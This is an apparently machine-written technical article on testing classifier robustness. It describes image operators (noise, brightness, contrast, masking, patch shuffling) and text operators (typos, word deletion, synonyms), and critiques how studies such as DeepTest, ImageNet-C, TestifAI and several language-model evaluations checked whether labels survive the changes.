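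Xia and colleagues provide better evidence of a fault. They asked a model that handles both images and text whether a certain object was in the picture, using 1,000 images and copies cut into small squares and shuffled. When the object was present, shuffling lowered the model's confidence in "yes". Whether this is a fault is hard to judge, since a dog cut into small squares is arguably no longer a dog. When the object was absent, shuffling raised the model's confidence in "yes", on average above "no". The correct answer in that case is still "no", because shuffling a picture can't add an object to it.

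The point at which the tester shuffles also matters. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) gave the intact picture to the image-processing part of LLaVA 1.5, then shuffled the resulting pieces of information before passing them to the language part. Performance on four benchmarks fell by only 0.2% to 2.74%, which the study attributes to limited sensitivity to order. But each piece may carry a record of where in the picture it came from. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing this record significantly harmed spatial reasoning, although the effect was inconsistent in one model. The language part may therefore not need the pieces in order, so the small drop doesn't show that the model ignores position.

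Patch shuffling clearly preserves the label for some tasks. For example, rearranging a picture doesn't change which AI system generated it. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a network identified the generator of shuffled pictures with 99.4% accuracy with patches 32 pixels wide and 92.5% with patches 8 pixels wide. The network was also trained on shuffled pictures, so these results show that evidence of the generator survives shuffling, but not that a network trained only on unshuffled pictures would find it. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) found that training on shuffled images helped CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, to detect generated images, while other networks got worse or failed to learn.

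### Checking that the label survived

The most direct way to check whether a changed input keeps its label is to show it to people. Riccio and Tonella did this for five tools that alter or generate images until a classifier's prediction differs from the label of the starting image. The tools count every such image as misclassified.

Riccio and Tonella ran the tools on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, and recruited 220 people to say what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and the results leave out images on which they disagreed. An image is valid if people can recognize it as something the classifier is supposed to handle. The table gives averages over the tools. The last column is the product of the other two, calculated for each tool and then averaged.

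| Data | Valid images | Valid images that kept their label | Genuine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 79% | 76% |
| SVHN | 81% | 38% | 32% |
| ImageNet | 88% | 93% | 82% |

On house numbers, only about a third of the supposed errors were real. In most of the other cases, the image had turned into a different digit and the classifier's new answer was correct. Sinvad, the tool with the worst rate of such changes, produced images that people accepted as house numbers 90% of the time, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Sinvad alters the compressed description from which a generative network generates an image, and a small change to that description can produce a clear picture of something else.

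These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary changes such as mild blur. The tools search for images that change the prediction, and turning an image into a different digit is an easy way to change it. The experiment was also narrow, since every starting image showed either a 5 or a pizza. The raters are an imperfect standard too, because they disagreed about more than a quarter of the house numbers.

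Human checking is slow, so researchers have built automatic validators. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested use a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. If the network reconstructs a new image badly, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their results matched human judgments 78% of the time.

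The validators wrongly rejected some images and wrongly accepted others. One validator rejected 63% of the MNIST images from a tool that adds faint noise, because real MNIST images have a perfectly black background. People recognized all of them. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, but people accepted only 60% of those from Sinvad.

Even a perfect validator of this kind wouldn't detect changed labels, because it checks whether an image looks like the training data, and a 6 turned into a 9 does. The tester still needs a person or some other independent source to identify the digit.

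Another approach is to limit the severity of the change in advance. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test Cases*, describe a procedure for rotating, resizing and shifting small pictures of clothing:

1. Choose an operator, a sample of images and a deliberately wide range of settings, such as angles of rotation.
2. Apply random settings from that range.
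3. Look at the results for images that have lost their meaning or changed too much.
4. Narrow the range and repeat until both ends of it look acceptable.

This takes far less work than checking every image, and it would have caught the lighting operator that turned images black. But one range has to suit every image in the data set. A tilt that is harmless for a 0 may make a 1 look like a 7, so a range chosen by looking mostly at zeros would be too wide. Riccio and Tonella also warn that a limit on each change isn't enough if a tool applies many changes in a row. The limit should apply to the total difference from the original.

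Operators that follow a formula, such as adding the same number to every pixel to brighten an image, at least change the input predictably, but generative models don't. In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied testers who describe a change in words and let a model such as GPT-4V produce the new picture. They had 20 doctoral students judge whether the picture made sense, whether it matched the instruction, and whether everything else had stayed the same.

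None of the four generative models that Wang and colleagues tried could rotate an image, which any photo editor can do exactly. The models did much better at changes that no simple formula can make, such as dressing a dog in clothes or moving it to a library. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using generative models alongside the older operators. The models they tested are now old, so newer ones may be able to rotate images.

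The risk that a generator changes more than the tester asked for is harder to dismiss. One of Wang and colleagues' data sets consists of dog pictures labeled by breed. If a generator puts a husky in a library and also alters its face slightly, the dog may look more like a malamute, so a classifier that answers "malamute" would be right. Wang and colleagues found that existing automatic measures worked less well for such pictures, so someone who can tell the two breeds apart has to check them.

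## Noise, brightness and missing regions in images

A grayscale image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A color image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. The operators in this section change the numbers in test images, not in training images, so they all produce input mutants.

### Five operators

In these formulas, $x$ is a pixel's old value and $x'$ is its new value. "Clip" means replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 255 with 255. This is needed because an ordinary image file can't store values outside that range.

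| Operator | New pixel value | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | $x' = \text{clip}(x + e)$, with a new random $e$ for each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | $x' = 0$ with probability $p/2$, $x' = 255$ with probability $p/2$, otherwise $x' = x$ | $p$ |
| Brightness shift | $x' = \text{clip}(x + \beta)$ | $\beta$ |
| Contrast scaling | $x' = \text{clip}(m + \alpha(x - m))$, where $m$ is the image's average value | $\alpha$ |
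| Masked region | $x' = c$ inside the region, $x' = x$ outside it | Size of the region |

Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ = 10 changes almost every pixel slightly, while salt-and-pepper noise with $p$ = 2% turns 2% of the pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged.

Some tools use a simpler contrast operator that multiplies every pixel by $\alpha$, which also brightens the image. With $\alpha = 1.5$, this operator changes a pixel of 100 to 150, while the version in the table changes it to 90 if the image's average is 120. Two studies that both report "contrast 1.5" may therefore have changed their images quite differently.

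The scale of the pixel values also matters. Many programs divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and a $\sigma$ of 0.1 on that scale equals 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. A tester who adds 50 to values between 0 and 1 turns the whole image white, and will wrongly conclude that the classifier fails on slightly brightened images.

Real camera noise is more complex than the noise either operator produces. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) describes it as a mixture of several kinds of noise that is stronger in dark pixels than in bright ones, whereas the Gaussian operator applies noise of the same strength to all pixels.

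### Brightening nine pixels

Here is a small piece of a photograph, with a pale object in the top two rows and a darker background in the third:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 210 | 230 |
| 200 | 220 | 240 |
| 60 | 80 | 100 |

Brightening by 60 should give 250, 270 and 290 in the top row, but clipping reduces the last two to 255:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 255 | 255 |
| 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 120 | 140 | 160 |

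The six different values in the pale object have become two, so most of its detail is lost. Subtracting 60 doesn't restore it, because five pixels that used to differ all become 195.

Darkening the original by 60 does no such damage:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 150 | 170 |
| 140 | 160 | 180 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 |

All nine values are still different, and adding 60 restores the original exactly. For a photograph taken at night, darkening rather than brightening would destroy the detail. A tester should therefore try both directions and report them separately. Some benchmarks try only one, such as *MNIST-C* (2019), a collection of damaged MNIST digits whose brightness operator only brightens.

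Brightening and darkening differ even when clipping destroys no detail. An MNIST digit is a white stroke on a black background. Brightening it by 60 raises the background from 0 to 60 and leaves the stroke at 255, while darkening it by 60 leaves the background at 0 and lowers the stroke to 195. The contrast between stroke and background is 195 in both images, but only the brightened image has a background unlike any in the training data.

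### What each change can reveal

Noise disturbs fine texture but leaves large shapes recognizable, so a classifier that fails under mild noise probably relies on texture. The classes it wrongly predicts are also informative. *Robustness and Overfitting Behavior of Implicit Background Models* (2020) reports that noise tended to make a model predict frogs and birds, whose textures resemble noise. Strong brightening made a heavily overfitted model predict planes and ships, possibly because the brightening erased the details that identify other classes.

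A brightness shift adds the same number to every pixel, so the differences between pixels stay the same unless values are clipped. A classifier that relies on those differences should give the same prediction. If its prediction changes under a small shift, it is probably using absolute intensity, for example by classifying dark pictures as wolves and bright ones as dogs. Contrast scaling shrinks or stretches the differences, so it tests whether the prediction depends on their size.

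Masking a small part of an image tests whether a prediction depends on that part. Suppose most of the horse photographs in a training set carry the same watermark. A tester can slide a small gray square across a horse photograph and run the classifier at each position. If the prediction changes only when the square covers the watermark, the classifier has learned to recognize the watermark. If it changes only when the square covers the horse's head, the result is harder to interpret, since people look at the head too. The mask can also change the correct label, because an 8 with its left edge covered may look like a 3. The square also adds sharp edges to the image, so repeating the test with a different fill color is worthwhile.

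Any of these changes can expose a mismatch in preprocessing (the resizing, rescaling and compression applied before an image reaches the network). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that scores on one popular benchmark differed significantly depending on whether the model received the benchmark's compressed image files or the same corruptions applied in memory. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ramos and colleagues, who found that a network's internal features encode how a picture was taken and processed, sometimes strongly enough to outweigh the picture's content. As a simple precaution, testers can send unaltered images through the same steps as the mutants. If accuracy on those images is already lower than expected, the problem is in the preprocessing.

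Finally, a failure can reveal a gap in the training data. For example, if all the training photos were taken at midday, the classifier has not been trained to recognize anything at dusk.

### DeepTest

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. They increased brightness by 10 to 100 in steps of 10, but never reduced it, and changed contrast by multiplying pixel values by 1.2 to 3.0. Besides applying the blur, rotation, fog and rain mentioned earlier, they shifted, resized and sheared the images.

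A steering angle has no single correct value, so they needed a rule for what counts as an error. They compared the network's angle for the altered image, $\theta_t$, with the human driver's angle, $\hat\theta$, and accepted it if

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

where $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's average squared error on the original images. With $\lambda$ = 5, they counted 6,339 errors. They also checked the errors by hand and judged 130 of them to be acceptable steering.

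Brightness accounted for only 144 of the 6,339 errors, and contrast for 43. Fog accounted for 4,448, of which 4,112 came from a single network. The number of errors also depends heavily on $\lambda$. The simple changes, which exclude fog, rain and combinations, produced 23,391 errors with $\lambda$ = 1, 330 with $\lambda$ = 5 and only three with $\lambda$ = 10.

Tian and colleagues also filtered the simple changes, counting errors only at settings where the network's average error stayed close to its average on the original images. They did this because some changes, such as a large rotation, can change the correct steering angle. The filter removes many false alarms, but it also removes real failures. If a network steers badly in every strongly brightened image, its average error rises and the filter drops that setting, so the worst failures are not counted.

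### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to stop researchers from picking the changes that suited their model (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). Three of its 15 corruptions are types of noise, including a color version of salt-and-pepper noise. The others include brightness, contrast, fog and four kinds of blur.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compare each model with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images a model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

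$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

If AlexNet gets 80% of the images wrong on average over the five severities and a second model gets 60% wrong, the second model's corruption error is 75%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these errors over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7%.

| Images | ResNet-50's errors as a share of AlexNet's |
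|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55% |
| Brightness | 57% |
| Contrast | 71% |
| Gaussian noise | 80% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (color) | 83% |

ResNet-50 kept nearly all of its lead over AlexNet on brightened images but lost more than half of it under noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that the corruptions reduced ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's, with a loss 105% as large. ResNet-50 still made fewer errors on corrupted images, mainly because it was more accurate in general.

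They also report evidence that texture was part of the problem. Training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs plus copies repainted in other styles, which makes texture a less reliable clue, reduced its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%.

ImageNet-C has no masked regions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark also lacks rotations and shifts. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore no evidence that a classifier can handle any of these changes.

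### Newer vision models

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large vision model that learns from unlabeled images and reports that it scored 19.6, where lower is better. Its predecessor DINOv2 scored 24.1, and Google's SigLIP 2 scored 30.0. If these are mean corruption errors, as seems likely, DINOv3 makes about a quarter as many errors as ResNet-50 did.

Some of the improvement may come from models having seen similar distortions in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that large image collections from the web already contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. They therefore designed six stranger distortions, two of which resemble the operators here. One lightens and darkens alternate squares of the image in a checkerboard pattern. The other scatters small pieces of other photographs over the image,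 covering between 66% and 92% of the object. The classifier chooses among 16 categories, so random guessing gets about 6% right.

| Classifier | Light and dark squares | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| EVA-G, the best model overall | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| Best of 19 people | 63.4% | 35.7% |

The progress is real, since ResNet-50 does badly on changes that the newer models handle better than people do. But Li and colleagues suspect that the models score well on scattered pieces because they recognize the mostly covered object from the bits of background that remain. A classifier that relies mostly on water to identify boats would do well on this test but badly on a photograph of a boat in a garage.

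The newest models often answer questions about pictures instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, under 49 kinds of change. Strong darkening lowered accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, by only 1.6 percentage points on average. A mild blur that imitates frosted glass lowered it by 8.1 points, and enlarging the image by resampling could lower it by 34 points.

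Saxena and colleagues conclude that severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is true when comparing different mutations, such as a "low" blur and a "high" darkening, because their labels come from separate scales that someone set by eye. It doesn't follow that increasing the same blur is harmless.

A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the model can answer without the image. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the images. On MMBench, accuracy fell by 44 to 51 points, so the models mostly relied on the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, one Qwen model got 31.5% right with the images and 24.4% without them. Damaging the images slightly raised this model's average score, which should not be counted as robustness.

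Small specialized classifiers can still be very fragile. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants from photographs, with 99.57% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy was still 97.11% at the second of five noise levels, but fell to 67.33% at the third and 20.16% at the fifth. Brightening lowered accuracy to 90.21% at the first level and 23.85% at the fifth, and the strongest darkening lowered it to 23.21%. Blur and JPEG compression, which are closest to what the camera and its software had already done to the training photographs, reduced accuracy the least. These failures seem to reflect a gap in the training conditions, and a farmer photographing leaves in full sun could encounter them.

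### Noise and brightness together

A classifier can pass a noise test and a brightness test and still fail when an image is both noisy and bright. Suppose it scores "cat" 10 points above "dog" for a picture of a cat, and noise and brightening each reduce that lead by 6 points. Either change alone leaves "cat" ahead by 4, but if the effects add, both together put "dog" ahead by 2. If 40 of 100 test images behave this way and the other 60 are classified correctly in all three tests, the classifier gets 100% on each separate test and 60% on the combined one.

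The obvious remedy is to test the combinations, but there are a great many of them. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, offer a way to run only some and estimate the rest. The tool works like this:

1. The user chooses some changes and the severities that matter, usually from 0 (no change) to 5. Three changes with six levels each give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.
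2. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes. For each altered image, it records the severities and whether the classifier was right.
3. It trains a random forest on those records. The forest never sees an image. It learns to predict from the severities alone how often the classifier will be right.
4. The forest estimates accuracy for the 125 combinations that TestifAI didn't run.
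5. The user asks about any part of the range, for example "zoom above 2, or brightness 5 with blur 1", and gets the average accuracy over the matching combinations.

Running 91 combinations instead of 216 cuts the number of predictions by 58%. TestifAI cuts it further by testing each combination on 100 images at a time and stopping once the accuracy estimate settles.

Arif and colleagues tried it on five tasks:

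| Task | Three changes | Accuracy without changes | Predictions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 98.4% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 94.7% | 62% |
| Objects in street scenes | Shift, resizing, contrast | 82.2% | 73% |
| Traffic signs | Darkening, transmission errors, blur | 97.6% | 83% |
| Pairs of questions (text) | Synonyms, typos, contractions | 91.2% | 58% |

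To check the estimates, they also ran all 216 combinations. More than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, and for the CIFAR-10 photographs and the question pairs, all were within 5 points. But the forest had trained on 91 of the 216 combinations, so its estimates for those should be nearly right. If all the bad estimates were among the other 125, as many as one in six of those could be off by more than 10 points.

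A harder check uses only the 27 combinations where all three changes have severity 3 or more, none of which TestifAI had run. The average estimate for that group was off by up to 11 points. Arif and colleagues put the overall error below 7%, which makes the estimates accurate enough to find dangerous combinations but too rough to certify that a classifier is safe under a given one. They describe a positive error as pessimistic, but they define the error as the estimate minus the true value, so a positive error means the tool overestimated the classifier.

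Multiplying a classifier's accuracies under separate changes gives its accuracy under all of them together only if the changes act independently and the classifier makes almost no mistakes on unaltered images. Arif and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gets 90%, 80% and 70% right under three separate changes. If the changes act independently, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three. They suggest a statistical test for independence. The street-scene model shows why accuracy on unaltered images also matters, since it gets only 82.2% of them right. If two changes had no effect, it would score 82.2% under each and under both together, but multiplying would predict 67.6% for both. A tester can avoid this error by counting only images that the classifier originally gets right.

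Order can matter too, because pixel values are clipped at 255. For example, a pixel of 250 might receive a brightness shift of +60 and a noise value of −20. Brightening first gives 255, and the noise then lowers it to 235. Adding the noise first gives 230, and brightening then raises it to 255, so the noise has no effect. Counting each order separately would raise the number of combinations from 216 to 916.

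The savings grow with the number of changes. Four changes give 1,296 combinations, and 171 of them (13%) involve at most two changes. Arif and colleagues found that the estimates stayed about as accurate as with three changes. The method assumes that testing changes in pairs reveals most of what happens when three or four occur together. TestifAI can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular changes coincide, so Arif and colleagues recommend running a few three-way combinations as a check.

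Combining changes also makes an image more likely to become unrecognizable. TestifAI can estimate image quality in the same way as accuracy, using a measure of how much a set of altered images differs from the originals, and the user can then exclude combinations beyond some limit. Adding up the severities is a poor substitute, since two street-scene combinations had the same total severity of 10, but one differed from the originals twice as much as the other. People still have to look at a sample of the images, because in some CIFAR-10 examples the image with the worse quality score was easier to recognize.

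### Training on the changes used for testing

If a classifier fails the noise test, its developer will usually add noise to the training images and retrain it. This can help with some other changes to the images but not all. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise improved results on many corruptions the model hadn't trained on. This training matched the best ImageNet-C results for a ResNet-50 at the time. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that training with Gaussian noise helped with other noise but made the model much worse on fog and contrast.

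Both findings can be right, because the average over 15 corruptions can rise while the scores for two of them, fog and low contrast, fall. A plausible reason for the drop is that a model trained on noisy images learns to ignore small differences between neighboring pixels, and a low-contrast image contains only small differences. If $\alpha$ = 0.1, a difference of 40 between pixel values at an edge shrinks to 4, which the model has learned to treat as noise.

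Earlier results were more discouraging. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite studies in which training on one kind of blur didn't carry over to other kinds. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that some popular training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because the changes they used resembled its corruptions.

Training a model on the same changes used in the test can greatly improve its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a large model on their own six distortions to see whether the distorted images could still be classified. On one distortion, which redraws the picture as short vertical lines, the model's accuracy at the highest severity rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. They warn against training on the distortions if the aim is to measure robustness, since the model had learned those particular six.

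In AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems*, a tool searched for errors in a model that recognizes human activities from the positions of people's joints. Its only mutation operator was a mirror image. The tool found 2,193 errors at first, and 94 after the developers retrained the model with altered data. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell only slightly, from 65.3% to 64.3%. AI Singapore concludes that the new model will probably handle "new and unseen inputs" better. If the retraining used mirror images, as seems likely, the result shows a useful improvement on mirror images, but it doesn't show whether the model copes better with poor lighting or a hidden arm.

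DeepTest has the same problem. Tian and colleagues retrained one steering network with two-thirds of their foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, but the test images had the same fog and rain effects as the retraining images. The frames also came from a driving recording, so many of the test frames were probably nearly identical to training frames.

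In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) trained one MNIST model on ordinary digits and another on altered ones, then tested each on both kinds. A model trained on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees was slightly less accurate on ordinary digits, classifying 98.72% of them correctly, compared with 99.26% for the model trained only on ordinary digits.

The design still needs a test with changes that neither model has trained on. If training included noise and brightness, the tester can hold back contrast and masks, and report results for familiar and unfamiliar changes separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich built this separation into ImageNet-C by supplying four extra corruptions for developers to use while tuning their models. They discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so. Rusak and colleagues' speckle noise is one of the four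 extras, and Gaussian noise is one of the 15.

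## Spelling errors, missing words and substitutions in text

A tester can raise a pixel from 200 to 201 without anyone noticing, but the smallest possible change to text is a whole character, which a reader can see. Testers therefore measure severity in text by the amount changed, such as the number of misspelled words in a review or the share of words removed.

Deleting "not" can reverse a review's label, whereas changing a single pixel rarely affects an image's label. Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) note in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* that changing even one character can be enough to reverse a text's label. For example, a typo that turns "now" into "not" makes "The plot is now clear" a complaint.

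The lowest severity can cause most of the accuracy loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) made one small character change in each film review, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 18.4 percentage points on average. Allowing up to four changes per review increased the loss only to 21.9 points.

### Eight operators on one review

The table applies the common text operators to the same favorable review, "The acting in this film is superb."

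| Operator | Changed review | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighboring characters | The acting in this film is supreb. | Favorable |
| Delete a character | The acting in this film is supeb. | Favorable |
| Insert a character | The acting in this film is supekrb. | Favorable |
| Replace a character with a neighbor on the keyboard | The acting in this film is supetb. | Favorable |
| Delete a word | The acting in this film is. | None |
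| Repeat a word | The acting in this film is superb superb. | Favorable |
| Replace a word with a synonym | The acting in this film is excellent. | Favorable |
| Negate the verb | The acting in this film is not superb. | Probably unfavorable |

The four character operators test whether a classifier depends on exact spelling. People can still read "supetb", so a changed prediction is an error.

Deleting a sentiment word tests whether a prediction depends on that word alone. The test works better on longer reviews. If a critic praises the acting, the music and the ending, the review is still favorable without "superb", so a classifier that changes its answer was relying too heavily on that word.

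Substituting synonyms and repeating words test whether a classifier depends on specific phrases. A classifier that has learned "superb acting" as a fixed phrase may fail on "excellent acting". Negating a short review usually changes its label, so a classifier that still gives the same label is probably relying on "superb" and not accounting for "not".

Synonyms chosen automatically are often poor, because a dictionary doesn't show which meaning of a word the writer intended. Moradi and Samwald's test changed a question about the diameter of a golf ball to "What is the diam of a golf game ball?" A wrong answer to the changed question is weak evidence that the model can't handle synonyms.

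### How a typo changes the tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, rather than as individual letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a set of learned numbers for each one. Common words usually have their own token. Depending on the tokenizer, "superb" might be a single token, while "supreb" might become "sup", "re" and "b". These fragments have little to do with praise, so the model has to infer the intended word from the context.

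Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect of this splitting. They replaced each character with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$, or dropped each word with the same probability. Replacing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words.

They also tested nine models that represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. The score was how well the models' similarity ratings for pairs of sentences agreed with people's ratings. It fell approximately as

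$$\frac{\text{score}(\varepsilon)}{\text{score}(0)} = e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

with $k$ between 1.41 and 1.57 for dropped words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for changed characters. At $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the models therefore keep about 86% of their score when words are missing, but only 42% to 57% when characters are wrong.

Part of this gap comes from using the same $\varepsilon$ for both operators. Dropping 10% of the words affects one word in ten, but giving each character a 10% chance of changing damages about four in ten five-letter words, since each stays intact with probability 0.9⁵ = 59%. To compare the harm done by typos and missing words, a tester should damage the same number of words with each operator. Tao and colleagues found that when the two operators disturbed the tokens equally, removing an important word changed a model's representation more than misspelling one.

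All nine models reacted almost identically to missing words, but their reactions to typos varied widely. Reactions to typos varied much less among models that shared a tokenizer. The results of a typo test on one model are therefore a poor guide to how a model with a different tokenizer will react.

### Early tests and hand-corrected labels

Desai and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier that were popular before large language models. They deleted either the most important word in each text or, for comparison, a random one. They identified the most important word with LIME, a tool that repeatedly removes random words and estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction. The table gives the accuracy of their LSTM on film reviews.

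| Reviews | Unchanged | Random word deleted | Most important word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, 18 words on average | 89.5% | 84.7% | 77.0% |
| Full reviews, 233 words on average | 90.1% | 89.5% | 87.1% |

Accuracy fell much more on the short reviews, because they contain fewer other clues. But some of this drop may come from labels that no longer apply because the deleted word was the only one that expressed an opinion. Desai and colleagues didn't check for this. They also damaged up to eight words per review with typos, stray symbols or synonyms. On the short reviews, this lowered the LSTM's accuracy by as much as 37.9%, to little better than guessing. A person might also struggle with an 18-word sentence with eight damaged words.

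Moradi and Samwald checked the labels for three operators that often change the meaning: deleting words, replacing them with synonyms, and adding or removing negation. Three people read the changed texts, corrected the labels where necessary and discarded any that no longer made sense, until they had 200 usable texts per data set. Each text took about a minute, so checking 10,000 would take about 167 hours.

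The table shows accuracy on film reviews with at most one change each. ELMo is an older language model that builds word representations from characters.

| Change | RoBERTa | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| Insert a character | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| Delete a character | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Replace a character | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| Swap two characters | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Delete a word | 74.5% | 72.0% |
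| Repeat a word | 90.1% | 80.6% |
| Replace with a synonym | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Add or remove negation | 83.9% | 75.4% |

ELMo scored 6.4 points below RoBERTa before the text was changed, but slightly above it after all four kinds of typo. This fits the tokenizer explanation, since ELMo reads characters, which should help with misspelled words but not with missing ones. The negation row is scored against the corrected labels, so it shows that RoBERTa mostly changed its answer when it should have.

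Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people to judge a sample of changed texts. For the character operators, repeated words and changes to verb forms, 94% of the texts kept their meaning. For deletion, synonyms, negation and reordered words, only 39% still made sense with the old label, 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. A tester who didn't check these texts would score 61% of them against a label that no longer fits.

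Moradi and Samwald checked all but the reordered texts by hand. They assumed that reordering wouldn't change the meaning, although their survey placed it among the risky operators.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to label reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then changed one word in each review and asked again. They list 983 product reviews from Amazon and 1,101 film reviews from the SST collection.

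| One-word change | Amazon | SST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.7% |
| Typo | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| Synonym | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Look-alike characters | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| Word that sounds the same | 84.5% | 74.2% |

Ouyang and colleagues don't say which model produced these figures. They accessed ChatGPT through OpenAI's API and mention both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. ChatGPT also changed during the study. They ran the same Amazon test in June and December 2023, and the later version was worse at recognizing neutral reviews.

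The number of film reviews is also doubtful. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 gives any of the four SST accuracies after changes. All four, and the accuracy before changes, exactly fit a sample of 31 reviews. If that was the sample, ChatGPT got 25 reviews right before the typos and 19 after. Thirty-one reviews would be too few to measure the effect of typos precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy after typos would run from about 44% to 76%.

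Another weakness of the Amazon sample is that about 89.9% of its reviews are positive. A program that labelled every review positive would therefore have scored slightly higher than ChatGPT did on the unchanged reviews.

Synonyms did more harm than typos, but Ouyang and colleagues chose the synonyms with a method designed to fool classifiers. One substitution turned a "fabric of complex ideas" into a "cloth of complex ideas", which is no longer natural English. They conclude that ChatGPT is robust against all four changes and only "a bit weaker" against synonyms. This seems inconsistent with the results on SST, where accuracy fell by more than half.

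### Newer language models

Later models still make more mistakes when the text contains typos, but how many more varies widely. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models on requests to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm. The models had to choose each request's purpose from 60 options. The table covers four of the 28 models that did reasonably well on unchanged requests.

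| Model | Accuracy lost to typos |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9 points |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 11.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 points |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on unchanged requests, at 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy nine times as much as they reduced that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A developer who expects typos therefore can't choose a model by its accuracy on unchanged requests. The exact ranking is less certain, because Ganesh and colleagues used 500 requests and only one random set of typos.

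The DeepSeek figure needs particular caution. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, but Ganesh and colleagues cut off every response after 20 tokens. Because of this limit, a smaller DeepSeek model scored zero even on the unchanged requests. Typos may have made the larger model reason for longer and reach the limit before answering, rather than misunderstand the request.

Converting the requests to lowercase changed the scores of all 28 models by exactly 0.0 points. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that capitalization doesn't matter for this task. But an exact zero for so many models suggests that the requests were already in lowercase. If so, the operator produced copies identical to the originals, and the test did not measure the effect of capitalization. Counting how many inputs an operator changes would reveal this problem.

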